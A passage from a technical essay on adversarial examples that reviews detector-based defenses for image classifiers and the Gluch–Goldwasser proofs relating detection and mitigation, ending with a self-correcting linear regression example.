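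The modifier produced these errors without trying to fool the master network. An attacker who knew about both networks could search directly for an image that the guardian accepts and the master mislabels. Chen and colleagues left this attacker to future work. Also in 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* surveyed ten detection methods and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the specific defense.

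Chen and colleagues also report at least 95% accuracy under four C&W attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.6, where pixel values span a range of 1. Changes that large can turn every image the same uniform gray, so those attacks were far weaker than the worst case.

### Detection and mitigation without a distance limit

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a related result with no limit on the size of the perturbation. In its setting, an honest trainer gives the attacker a model f but may keep some information private, and the attacker sends back a batch of inputs. In a defense by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag the batch, while in a defense by mitigation it also returns its own answers. All parties run in polynomial time and can draw labeled samples of the task.

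Let e be the allowed error rate and d the allowed probability of failure. Up to a negligible extra probability in the last two cases, both defenses must satisfy three conditions:

- Correctness: with probability at least 1 − d, the error rate of f on ordinary inputs is at most e.
- Completeness: the defender leaves a batch of ordinary inputs unflagged with probability at least 1 − d.
- Soundness: for every polynomial-size attacker, the probability that a batch goes unflagged with an error rate above e is at most d. Detection counts the errors of f, and mitigation counts the errors in the defender's answers.

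Their lemma applies to classification tasks, where each input has exactly one right answer. Any such task has a defense by detection if and only if it has a defense by mitigation. The lemma needs no cryptographic assumptions and, unlike Tramèr's reduction, keeps the defense efficient.

One direction of the proof is simple. To turn detection into mitigation, the defender returns f's answers along with the detector's flag. If f makes too many errors, the detector flags the batch, which satisfies the definition. The defender corrects nothing, so the lemma does not show that a system able to detect attacks can also recover the right labels.

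The other direction, from mitigation to detection, is more relevant to self-correction. The defender flags a batch if the mitigation procedure flags it, or if the procedure's answers differ from those of f on more than a fraction 4e of the inputs. Suppose f is wrong on more than a fraction 7e of an unflagged batch. The procedure disagrees with f on at most 4e, so it must be wrong on more than 3e, which soundness makes unlikely. On ordinary inputs, both f and the procedure are mostly right, so they rarely differ by enough to raise a false alarm. A classifier that reliably corrects its first answers can therefore also detect attacks by comparing its first and final labels. The conversion weakens the guarantees by constant factors.

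This proof fails for generative tasks, because two different answers can both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser show that the equivalence fails too, assuming that three cryptographic tools exist: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs (short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement) and strongly unforgeable signatures. Under those assumptions, there is a generative task for which the following holds for every sample limit K:

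- A defense by mitigation exists in which the trainer uses K samples, the defender uses on the order of √K, and the attacker uses a number that grows more slowly than K.
- No defense by detection exists in which the trainer uses K samples, even if the detector's samples are polynomial in K and the attacker uses only a constant number.

The theorem uses a task built for the proof, in which inputs have levels of difficulty and a valid answer to an input is itself a harder input. The attacker feeds the model f its own answers until it fails, then encrypts the input that caused the failure so that a detector cannot tell it from an ordinary one. The mitigating defender uses fresh samples to build a slightly stronger model, which can answer that input. This advantage comes from data that f never had, so the theorem does not show that running the same network for more rounds would help.

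### A task where revision provably works

Gluch and Goldwasser also point to a 2024 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, which uses the structure of the correct answers to mitigate attacks on linear and low-degree polynomial regression. A simple version works in arithmetic modulo a prime number. Suppose the correct answer g(x) is a linear function of the input with no constant term, and a model f gives the right answer on 99% of all possible inputs. An attacker picks an x on which f is wrong. The defender draws a random input r and computes

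f(x + r) − f(r)

Since g is linear, g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x). The inputs x + r and r are each uniformly random on their own, so f is wrong on each with probability 1%, and f(x + r) − f(r) equals g(x) at least 98% of the time. A majority vote over several independent draws of r makes an error very unlikely for any x the attacker picks, provided the attacker cannot predict the draws.

The model recovers from its error here without retraining because a known equation links the right answer at x to the right answers at random inputs, where the model is usually correct. Researchers know of no comparable equation for photograph labels. If we add a random image to a picture of a cat, the labels of the random image and the sum do not determine the label "cat".
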